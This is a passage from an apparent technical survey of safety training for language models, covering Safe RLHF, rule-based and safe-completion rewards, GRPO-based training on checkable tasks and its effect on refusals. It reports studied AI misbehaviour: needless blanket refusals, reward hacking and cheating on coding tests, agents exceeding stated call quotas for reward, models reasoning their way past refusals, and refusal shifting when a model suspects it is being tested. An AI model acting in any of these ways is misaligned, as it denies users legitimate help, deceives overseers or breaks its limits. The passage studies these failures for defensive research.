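where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)$ and keeps adjusting $\lambda$. While the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and safety counts for more. Once the model is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls, so there is less pressure to become even more cautious.

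Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights on the penalty for harmful answers, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Very high weights made the model safer but less helpful, and very low weights did the opposite. Even the moderate weights did worse than the adjustable one. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated it as more helpful. Some of the test prompts came from the same attack sessions as the training prompts, so the model would probably do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

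*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the cost limit. Even a model guaranteed to meet it could still give an attacker harmful answers, because the limit applies to the average cost across answers. If the limit $d$ is zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9.

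### Refusing as a cheap way to score

Some early Anthropic models scored very well on harmlessness but recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Answering "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and it is much easier for a model to learn than being helpful.

The labels made this worse because workers had picked the more harmful answer at each turn. The data therefore showed the model what to avoid but included few very good replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to behave like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They partly fixed the over-refusal by training on more helpfulness prompts, and recommended that others ask workers to choose the best answer.

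In a more extreme case at OpenAI, the first model trained on human safety labels had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the test (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*). Only a third of the harmless training prompts came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, although safety data made up just 1% of its training set. The researchers fixed this imbalance by adding a low-ranked refusal to every harmless prompt.

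An alternative is to write the standard down and have a model apply it. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human comparisons for helpfulness but generated the harmlessness training data with a model guided by written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to make SFT examples, then chooses between pairs of answers to make comparisons for the reward model. This is much cheaper than hiring people to read harmful text. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful, when a company needs to specify which requests to refuse and in what style.

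Their rule-based rewards break a policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x, y) = R(x, y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x, y),$$

where $R$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. A short program chooses the weights $w_i$ so that answers rank in the order the policy requires. For a harmful request, a polite refusal should beat a judgmental one, which should beat compliance. For a harmless request, a refusal loses reward as soon as the model tries one, whether or not any annotator ever saw an example. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

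The table shows results from the researchers' own blind ratings, with the corrected human labels.

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave a better balance of safety and usefulness, but the resulting model was less safe than the one trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, the model trained with rules produced disallowed content 4.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. With two other classifiers, the ratio was about four to one. Whether the better balance justifies the higher rate of disallowed content depends on how many times an attacker can try.

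The grader also has to be capable. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest did so 43.8% of the time. Larger graders produced fewer needless refusals, while safety stayed about the same.

### Rewarding safe partial help

These rules still require the developer to sort requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. Its training had focused on the user's apparent intent, which an attacker can disguise by rewording the question.

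For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training to what the answer contains. The SFT examples teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one model scores the answer's safety $s$ and another scores its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and refusals that suggest alternatives count as helpful. The reward is $r = h \cdot s$.

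When the two scores are multiplied, a detailed but dangerous answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ would get 0.6. Adding the scores would give the dangerous answer 1.0, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1. Multiplication doesn't completely remove the trade-off, because an answer that goes slightly too far, with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$, gets 0.63, which is more than the safe overview.

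OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious requests, it scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, although that scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark by definition. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

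Failures also became milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, but the matched pair showed a similar shift. None of these tests involved an attacker who kept trying until something worked, so they provide little evidence about resistance to jailbreaks.

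*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that moves from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes only how the model declines, not which requests it declines.

### Alarming words and unfamiliar prompts

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from good labels. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that the Safe RLHF cost model scored some safe answers as unsafe. One answer told a novelist that picking a lock without tools isn't realistic and suggested a locksmith. Another refused to help someone get into government databases, calling the idea "dangerous and unethical". The cost model seems to have scored the alarming words, even though the second answer used them to refuse. Training against such a score would discourage the language model from explaining its refusals. The score could also miss a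 harmful answer written in bland language.

Pandit and colleagues identify the rankings as a second possible cause. When workers compare two safe answers, the cost model has to give one a higher cost. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's score into the unsafe range. They propose training the cost model on safety labels alone. They chose their examples to support this method, and the examples don't distinguish between the two causes. A developer could distinguish them by rewording an answer without changing its meaning and checking whether the score changes.

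Finally, the labels cover only the prompts and answers that annotators saw. Some of OpenAI's annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. The annotators' individual tastes seem to matter less than these gaps in coverage. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on annotators whose choices weren't in the training data, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%.

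The usual sign that a reward model is outside its range is that its scores keep rising after people stop seeing improvement. Bai and colleagues looked for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained the assistant against one model and used the other as a check. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave increasingly higher scores than the second. Both models were trained on the same kind of data, so they could still share errors that this check would miss.

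Collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers keeps the reward model accurate as those answers change. Anthropic did this weekly, and Meta later did the same for Llama 2. This helps less with jailbreaks, because attackers look for the kinds of requests that no annotator has seen.

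## Training on tasks a program can check

Unlike a reward model, a test suite works the same way however unusual the answer is, so developers can train against tests for much longer before the reward becomes meaningless. Researchers at DeepSeek published the usual algorithm for this, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, credit the training method itself, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to *Tülu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024). *DeepSeek-R1* brought RLVR wide attention in 2025 by using it to train a model that reasons at length before it answers.

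### Turning a code change into a task

Many of Reflection's programming tasks start from a change that somebody has already made to a software project. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, an AI agent turns the change into a task as follows:

1. The agent takes the project as it stood before the change and works out how to build it and which tests the change affects.
2. It writes a verifier, the program that will decide whether an attempt earns reward, and keeps fixing the setup until everything runs.
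3. It packs the code, a problem statement, the verifier and the original change, which serves as a reference solution, into a container image. Any machine can start an identical copy of the environment from this image.
4. Reflection runs the verifier with and without the reference solution. The verifier has to fail without it and pass with it, and features that already worked must keep working.

During training, the model works in a sandbox, a disposable, isolated environment with restricted network access. It can read the problem statement and the code, but not the hidden tests or the reference solution. When it submits its changes, a separate sandbox applies them and runs the tests, so the model can't interfere with the grading by altering its own environment.

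The fourth step shows that a solution exists, but the tests may still be unfair. Suppose the task is to sort a list of surnames, and the hidden tests require "de Gaulle" to be under G. A model that puts it under D has completed the task as stated but gets no reward. The tests can also be too weak. If they use only one list of names, a model can pass by storing the sorted list.

Reflection has one judge look for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject. Where practical, the judge writes such a solution and runs it. A second judge writes down what the task requires before it sees the tests, then tries to pass them with incomplete or incorrect code. Reflection discards tasks that fail these reviews.

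For command-line tasks, a script containing the reference solution must earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that does nothing must earn zero in all five. Reflection also drops tasks that a strong model fails to solve within a set number of attempts. Some of these are probably hard rather than broken, but the two are difficult to tell apart, and a broken task teaches the model nothing. Finally, an attacking agent with a list of known tricks tries to earn full reward for a wrong solution, and Reflection removes every task on which the agent succeeds.

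Models keep finding new ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. To limit this, Reflection deletes the later project history from each image, since it may contain the answer, and has a language model judge read the submissions that pass. A submission that the judge flags earns no more than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection updated the judge's instructions during the run as new hacks appeared. So even the verified part of Beam's training relies partly on a language model's opinion, although the judge can only overturn passes.

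### The scale of Beam's run

Reflection gathered several million tasks of all kinds, including mathematics and science questions, and kept nearly one million. It ran more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, which is about 40 per second and roughly 100 per task.

The median rollout took 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. In roughly one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken over six hours. Waiting for the slowest would have left chips idle, so Reflection kept updating the weights while rollouts were in progress. A long rollout could therefore start under one version of the model and finish under another. On average, the tokens used in an update came from a version five updates old.

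The model reliably solved about 10% of the competitive programming problems in its training set at the start of training and about 70% by the end. It also improved on tasks it hadn't practised. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a stretch of the run with no search tasks. This helps a developer who wants a capable agent, but it also means that training on code can change what a model does on other tasks.

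### Grading each attempt against its siblings

GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares each one with the group. If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Training then makes every token in rollout $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

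If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing rollout has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each failing rollout has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433$, or about −0.58. The table gives the same calculation for other groups of eight.

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
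| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task, so Reflection filters out tasks that are too easy or too hard for the model it is training. Agashe and colleagues dealt with tasks that are too hard by adding worked examples to some prompts early in training and then phasing them out. On Q, a programming language that rarely appears in pretraining data, a model reached a 5.0% success rate with ordinary GRPO and 26.3% with GRPO plus the temporary examples.

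GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model takes irrelevant steps before solving the task, training reinforces those steps along with the solution. Any behavior that tends to accompany success becomes more common, whether or not it helped. The reward for a coding task doesn't take refusals into account, so training on it can affect them only through behavior that happens to accompany success.

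### When a reward for success changes safety

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for this effect. They assume the RLHF objective, with the test result in place of the reward model's score and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. They group the model's possible answers to a prompt into "paths", or broad approaches. Path $r$ succeeds with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$. They assume that training changes how often the model takes each path but not these two probabilities.

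As in RLHF, the best possible model multiplies each path's starting probability by a weight, here $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$, and rescales. Its average safety is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]},$$

where "ref" marks averages under the starting model. By the definition of covariance, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s\,w] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w] + \text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)$. Substituting this and subtracting the starting safety gives the drift:

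$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

If safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to succeed, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If unsafe paths succeed more often, safety falls.

For example, let $\beta$ be 0.5 and suppose that half the paths always succeed and half always fail. A successful path then has a weight of $e^2$, or about 7.39, and a failed one has a weight of 1. If half of each kind is safe, the model is 50% safe before training and 50% safe afterwards. Now suppose instead that 80% of the successful paths are unsafe and 80% of the failed ones are safe. The model still starts at 50%, but after training its safety is

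$$\frac{0.5 \times 7.39 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 7.39 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 27\%.$$

The penalty for drifting limits the damage in this example only because $\beta$ is fairly large. Cho and colleagues trained their models with $\beta$ at 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.001, a path that always succeeds has a weight of $e^{1000}$, so the ideal model would take only paths of that kind, and safety in the second case would fall to 20%. Real training stops well before that ideal. In practice, then, the protection has to come from safety and success being unrelated, or from stopping early, not from the penalty.

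On harmful requests, the theorem's formula gives a covariance of zero, because a program that checks mathematics gives no reward to any answer to a question about making a weapon, so every path has the same weight. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one prompt can change the answers to another. Beam got better at web search without practising it, and a model could become more compliant in the same indirect way, which the theorem doesn't cover.

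### Small changes after training on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues also tested real models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while SFT on reasoning examples raised it by 24.8 points. Individual results varied considerably, though. The table shows the results on the largest collection, 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. All the starting models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

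| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| 7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| 32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
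| 32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvements come from Math-7B, which had answered most of the harmful prompts before RLVR. The "Instruct" models had already learned to refuse, and they all got slightly worse on this collection. The 32-billion-parameter model's increase from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be chance, although it hardly changed on the other four collections. These results support the claim that RLVR roughly preserves safety, but not that it improves safety.

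The comparison with SFT is not entirely fair, because the RLVR models also learned much less. RLVR raised the 32B model's score on one set of competition math problems only from 81.6% to 82.2%, whereas the two SFT models reached 93.2% and 91.6%. On a harder set, the RLVR model scored 16.7% and the SFT models scored 60.0% and 53.3%. A method that barely changes a model will usually preserve its refusals too. Comparing RLVR and SFT models that had improved by the same amount would be more informative.

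Training that leaves a model's refusals intact also leaves their weaknesses intact. If a developer trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on code without affecting its safety at all, prefilling attacks would still work as often as before. Most of Cho and colleagues' prompts are plain harmful requests, with no attacker rewording them after each refusal. Their results are therefore evidence that this training need not remove refusals, but they provide very little evidence about whether the refusals would survive an attack.

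### Which behaviors grow, shrink or freeze

Reflection presents a method for predicting, before training starts, how reinforcement learning will change a behavior. The method uses the replicator equation from population genetics, which describes how a gene variant spreads if it gives its carriers an advantage.

Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction $q$ of rollouts, and those rollouts score on average $a$ standard deviations higher than the rest of their group. Since GRPO measures everything from the group mean, the rollouts with the behavior have an average advantage of $(1-q)a$ and the others have $-qa$. Each kind pushes the model towards itself in proportion to how common it is and how large its advantage is. The behavior therefore gains $c\,q(1-q)a$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training setup, and the alternatives lose the same amount. The log-odds of the behavior, $L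 = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, change by the difference:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\,c\,a\,q(1-q).$$

A behavior becomes more common if $a$ is positive, becomes less common if $a$ is negative, and stays where SFT left it if $a$ is close to zero. The speed of the change also depends on $q$, how common the behavior already is. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $q = 0.01$, so training moves the log-odds of the rare behavior about 25 times more slowly for the same advantage.

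Reflection measured $q$ and $a$ from a few dozen groups of rollouts before training and fitted the constant on a single completed run. It then tested a related equation, which predicts how much each part of the reward will rise, on 318 training runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the starting model's performance with several tries at each task.

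This strongly supports the equation about rewards, but the 318 runs didn't test the equation about individual behaviors. Reflection's evidence for that equation is that it correctly predicted whether certain misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used the equation to get rid of habits such as unnecessary formatting, but doesn't describe applying it to refusals.

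The following is therefore an inference. If the model never refuses during coding rollouts, then $q$ is zero for refusals and the equation gives no change. Coding practice would neither strengthen nor weaken refusals directly, however many rollouts the developer runs. That could explain how a model gets much better at programming while its refusals stay as shallow as SFT made them.

Training can directly reduce refusals if some of the tasks look risky. Suppose the developer includes legitimate security exercises and the model refuses one in twenty of them. Each refusal fails the tests and gets no reward, so $a$ is negative on any exercise where other attempts pass. Training then makes refusals rarer on the kind of request where a malicious user would want them gone, while the developer sees only a rising score. Like Cho and colleagues' theorem, the equation leaves out spill-over between prompts,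 so training could still change refusals indirectly where the equation predicts no direct change.

### Models that reason their way past a refusal

Other researchers have seen much larger losses. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 harmful requests to models before and after reasoning training on mathematics, science or code. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before the training and between 60% and 95% of the time after it. The researchers used no adversarial attacks, and the training data contained nothing harmful.

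Reasoning in favour of answering preceded 20% to 60% of the models' harmful answers. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the request did not mention this. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the same requests, the models still correctly labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe.

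The researchers found that activations associated with compliance were much stronger in s1.1-7B, one of these models, than in the model it was trained from, even before s1.1-7B began to reason. As it invented innocent explanations for harmful requests, the activations associated with harm weakened. When the researchers strengthened those activations, the model started refusing again. This suggests that the training taught the model to keep working towards an answer, and that it did this on harmful requests by finding a reason to comply.

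Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data restored the refusal that the model had before. The repaired version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and still reasoned well. The test used plain requests, however, so the repair may do little against a determined attacker.

Yong and Bach disagree with Cho and colleagues partly because of how answers were scored. Yong and Bach's judge rated answers from 1 to 5 with a threshold of 2, so a mildly unsafe answer could count as a failure. The classifier behind the table above did not count vague or very short harmful content. But both teams tested s1.1 models and found severe damage, so scoring can't explain the whole disagreement.

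The type of training probably matters more. s1.1 learned by SFT on written reasoning, which trains a model to produce text it wouldn't have produced itself. In RLVR, the model learns from its own rollouts, and the update makes the ones that pass more likely. That should disturb unrelated behavior less, and Cho and colleagues' results fit this explanation. But Yong and Bach found the same problem in two groups of models that they describe as trained only with reinforcement learning. The length of training and the amount the model improved may matter as much as the method.

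A production pipeline also includes safety data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions of the same pretrained models that had gone through only the SFT stage. The two versions of each model were very similar in how often they gave unsafe answers and how often they refused harmless prompts. Later training therefore changed little overall, but it may have included safety training that made up for losses elsewhere, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that the effects of safety training largely survived later training for helpfulness. Across all its training setups, though, safer agents were less helpful, and even training for both at once gave a result on the same line of trade-offs between safety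 and helpfulness.

Changes in refusal are also easy to attribute to the wrong training stage. In Olmo 3, a family of models with openly published training stages, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during preference training with DPO, mostly because the model refused less. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* examined the RLVR stage that followed. It compared how often the model refused when its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test with how often it refused otherwise, and found that the gap generally grew, although the measurements were noisy. If that holds for other models, a refusal rate that looks stable in tests could hide a decline in ordinary use.

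### Rewards that favour breaking a rule

The rewards discussed so far did not depend on whether an answer was safe. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) deliberately rewarded harmful answers, but only when the request was disguised as a mathematics problem. The model they trained, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, gave harmful answers to 8% of disguised requests before training and 82% after 60 updates. The rate barely rose on plainly worded requests, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that the refusals were intact.

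The researchers also tried to protect the model by first training it to follow written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. This slowed the change, to 60% after 60 updates, but after 120 the protected models were about as harmful as the unprotected one. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the protected models produced reasoning that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the unprotected model. In one case, the stated reason was that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The same training without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so that rule seems to have contributed little.

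No developer would reward harmful answers on purpose, but they can accidentally reward rule-breaking with a flawed coding task. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the same model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Its cheating rate on held-out problems that can only be passed by cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The earlier training on rules, including one against gaming tests, didn't prevent this either.

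A reward that measures real work can still teach a model to break rules. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which an agent could finish the job within a stated limit, such as a quota of calls to an outside service, but would get more done and receive more reward by exceeding it. This is the unfavourable case in Cho and colleagues' formula, since the most successful paths break the rule. Only a quarter of the training tasks had this conflict, but after 128 updates, a 4-billion-parameter model was exceeding the limit to gain reward in 97.9% of attempts on one of the tasks.

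Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the record of a rollout showed a breach. In theory, this works if the penalty is larger than the most extra reward a breach can earn over the best attempt that follows the rules. On 32 unfamiliar tasks, agents trained with the penalty and agents trained on the task reward alone both completed all of the work, but the first group did so without a breach 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the second. Applying the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the limits only partly corrected the behavior.

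A program can apply Shen's penalty because it can count calls to a service, but a similar penalty for harmful answers has to come from a judge.

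## Rewarding refusal with a judge and merging it with coding skill

Reflection trained two copies of Beam from the same starting point and then had the final model learn from both. The programming teacher practised the checkable tasks. The alignment teacher learned to refuse, to hold a conversation and to follow instructions. In the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, a judge labels each answer to a safety prompt as answered, refused or pivoted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the rule that turns these labels into rewards:

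| Request | Answered | Refused | Pivoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Harmful | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Under this rule, a flat "no" earns as much as a pivot that points someone to a support service. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, which multiplied safety by helpfulness, would have favoured the pivot. Reflection also penalises needless refusals in its training on open-ended conversation, where a grader flags answers that withhold content without good reason and each flag reduces the reward.

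The judge gets different information for each kind of task:

- **Single-turn requests:** the request and the answer.
- **Conversations of several turns:** the earlier turns as well.
- **Jailbreaks:** the plain request that the attacker disguised.
- **Agent tasks:** the earlier turns and the specific unsafe action that the agent should not take.

Showing the judge the plain request helps most when an attacker has encoded the request or placed it among innocent questions. It also makes the judge's job easier than that of the model in training, which has to recognise the request in its disguised form.

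Most of the tasks are single-turn. Every multi-turn task contains at least one harmful turn, so long harmless conversations have to come from other parts of the training mixture. The jailbreaks come from Reflection's own attacks, people working for its vendors, and Gray Swan's synthetic data. Gray Swan later ran the automated attacks on the finished model, Beam, which had probably been trained against some similar attacks.

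### Five harmful prompts for each harmless one

The safety tasks make up a fixed 5% of the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning mixture, with five harmful tasks for each harmless one. Let $h$ be the share of harmful requests that a model declines and $c$ the share of harmless requests that it answers. Its pass rate on such a set is

$$\frac{5h + c}{6}.$$

A model that refuses everything passes 5/6 of the tasks (83.3%), while one that answers everything passes 16.7%. Raising the refusal rate on harmful requests by one percentage point makes up for a rise of up to five points on harmless ones. A developer who chose between model versions by this score would therefore drift towards over-refusal.

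GRPO doesn't use this overall score, because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If a model refuses everything, all its answers to a given prompt earn the same reward, so training neither encourages nor corrects the behavior. The five-to-one ratio matters because it affects how many prompts push the model towards refusing and how many push it towards answering. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, and the model gives a mix of refusals and answers on 10% of each. Then 100 prompts push it towards refusing and 20 push it towards answering. If it gives a mix on half of the harmless prompts instead, 100 prompts push it each way.

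We therefore can't tell from the ratio alone how strongly training favours refusal. Reflection also drops tasks that the model already handles reliably after SFT, so training concentrates on unsolved cases.

Training on one kind of prompt can also change how the model responds to others. When Reflection trained the alignment teacher on tasks where an agent had to ask the user for missing information, the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, and Reflection had to add penalties to stop it. Refusal could spread in the same way, although most of the other 95% of the mixture rewards the model for doing what the user asked.

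### Failures too rare to train on

If the model refuses in all eight rollouts for a harmful prompt, it learns nothing from that prompt, even if it would comply on the hundredth attempt. The table shows how often a group of eight would contain at least one failure, and how often an attacker would succeed within 200 attempts, assuming attempts are independent.

| Chance of complying per attempt | Groups of eight with a failure | Attacker succeeds within 200 attempts |
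|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 18.1% |

A single failure in a group of eight has an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes hard against it. At a compliance rate of 0.1%, however, fewer than one group in a hundred contains a failure. Reflection's equation for rewards implies the same thing, because a reward rises in proportion to its spread within groups, and that spread disappears as the pass rate approaches 100%.

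Dropping tasks that the model already handles can make this worse. If a developer screened each prompt with 16 attempts, a prompt with a 1% failure rate would show no failures 85% of the time. Dropping it from training would be a sensible way to raise the average score, but the rare failure would remain, and an attacker could find it.

The judge's mistakes matter most on these same prompts. If every rollout is a proper refusal and the judge wrongly fails one, that refusal gets the full −2.65. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of refusals would make this mistake in 7.7% of such groups, as often as a model that complies 1% of the time would produce a real failure. Random mistakes should mostly cancel out over many prompts, but systematic ones won't, for example if the judge tends to fail refusals that name the danger.

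### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can also refuse for a bad reason, or write out harmful details in its reasoning before it refuses. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, therefore split the safety reward into four scores:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{harmless}} + R_{\text{consistent}} + R_{\text{useful}}.$$

The model earns rewards for identifying the risk as it reasons, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, giving an answer that follows from the reasoning, and offering safe advice. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

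GPT-4o assigns all of these rewards, although the researchers call them "verifiable". A program checks only the mathematics and coding tasks that the researchers mix in to preserve the model's other skills. To make the grading more accurate, another model writes guidelines for each prompt, including which risks good reasoning should mention. With these guidelines, GPT-4o's average error against human scores fell from 0.158 to 0.101.

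The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. "Ordinary GRPO" used a single reward for whether the response was safe. The reasoning score comes from a test of whether the model's reasoning identifies the risk.

| Training | Safe answers | Safe reasoning | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 24.6% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 98.8% | 27.3% | 99.2% |
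| SAVeR² | 98.9% | 77.9% | 98.4% |

Ordinary GRPO made nearly all the answers safe but barely changed the reasoning. The model learned to refuse, but not to explain what was wrong with the request. SAVeR² greatly improved the reasoning but did no better against these jailbreaks. Its overall safety average was 92.8%, compared with 78.7% for ordinary GRPO, but that average includes the reasoning score and a second score calculated partly from it. Without those two scores, the averages are 97.8% and 94.2%.

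SAVeR² also scaled to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, raising its reasoning score from 38.0% to 73.0%. Over-refusal was still a problem. Before training included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the 7B model refused an average of 47.7% of harmless prompts across three tests. Adding them reduced this to 22.3%, still above the original model's 4.7%, and lowered resistance to jailbreaks from 98.4% to 95.6%.

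To protect the model's other skills, the researchers adjust each update to the weights. Let $g_s$ be the direction of change that improves safety and $g_r$ the direction that improves reasoning on mathematics and code. If the two conflict, so that $g_s \cdot g_r < 0$, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

In a model with only two weights, $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$ would give $\tilde{g}_s = (0, 2)$. The safety update keeps its second part and loses the part that would undo progress on reasoning. This protects reasoning only approximately, and only for small steps. The researchers also calculate $g_r$ from the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety update, so the skills most at risk get the least protection. On a test of 166 programming problems, the 7B model solved 66 before safety training, 56 after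 safety training with the adjustment, and 54 after safety training without it.

GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human graders 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the score. A much weaker grader, Qwen2.5-7B, worked almost as well. The model trained with it gave safe answers 97.5% of the time on two tests, although the grader did so only 72.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model isn't just copying its grader. The guidelines probably help too, since a risk is easier to recognise when someone has already described it. The researchers acknowledge that high agreement with people doesn't rule out systematic bias in the grader.

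Other developers are more cautious about rewarding reasoning. Reflection monitors the programming teacher's reasoning for signs of cheating but doesn't use it to set rewards. A model rewarded for safe-looking reasoning may learn to produce it whether or not it reflects how the model reaches its answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* takes nearly the opposite approach to risky reasoning from SAVeR². Its model learns to think through a risky interpretation and still give a safe answer, instead of stopping the reasoning early, and so over-refuses less.

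### Training one skill after another

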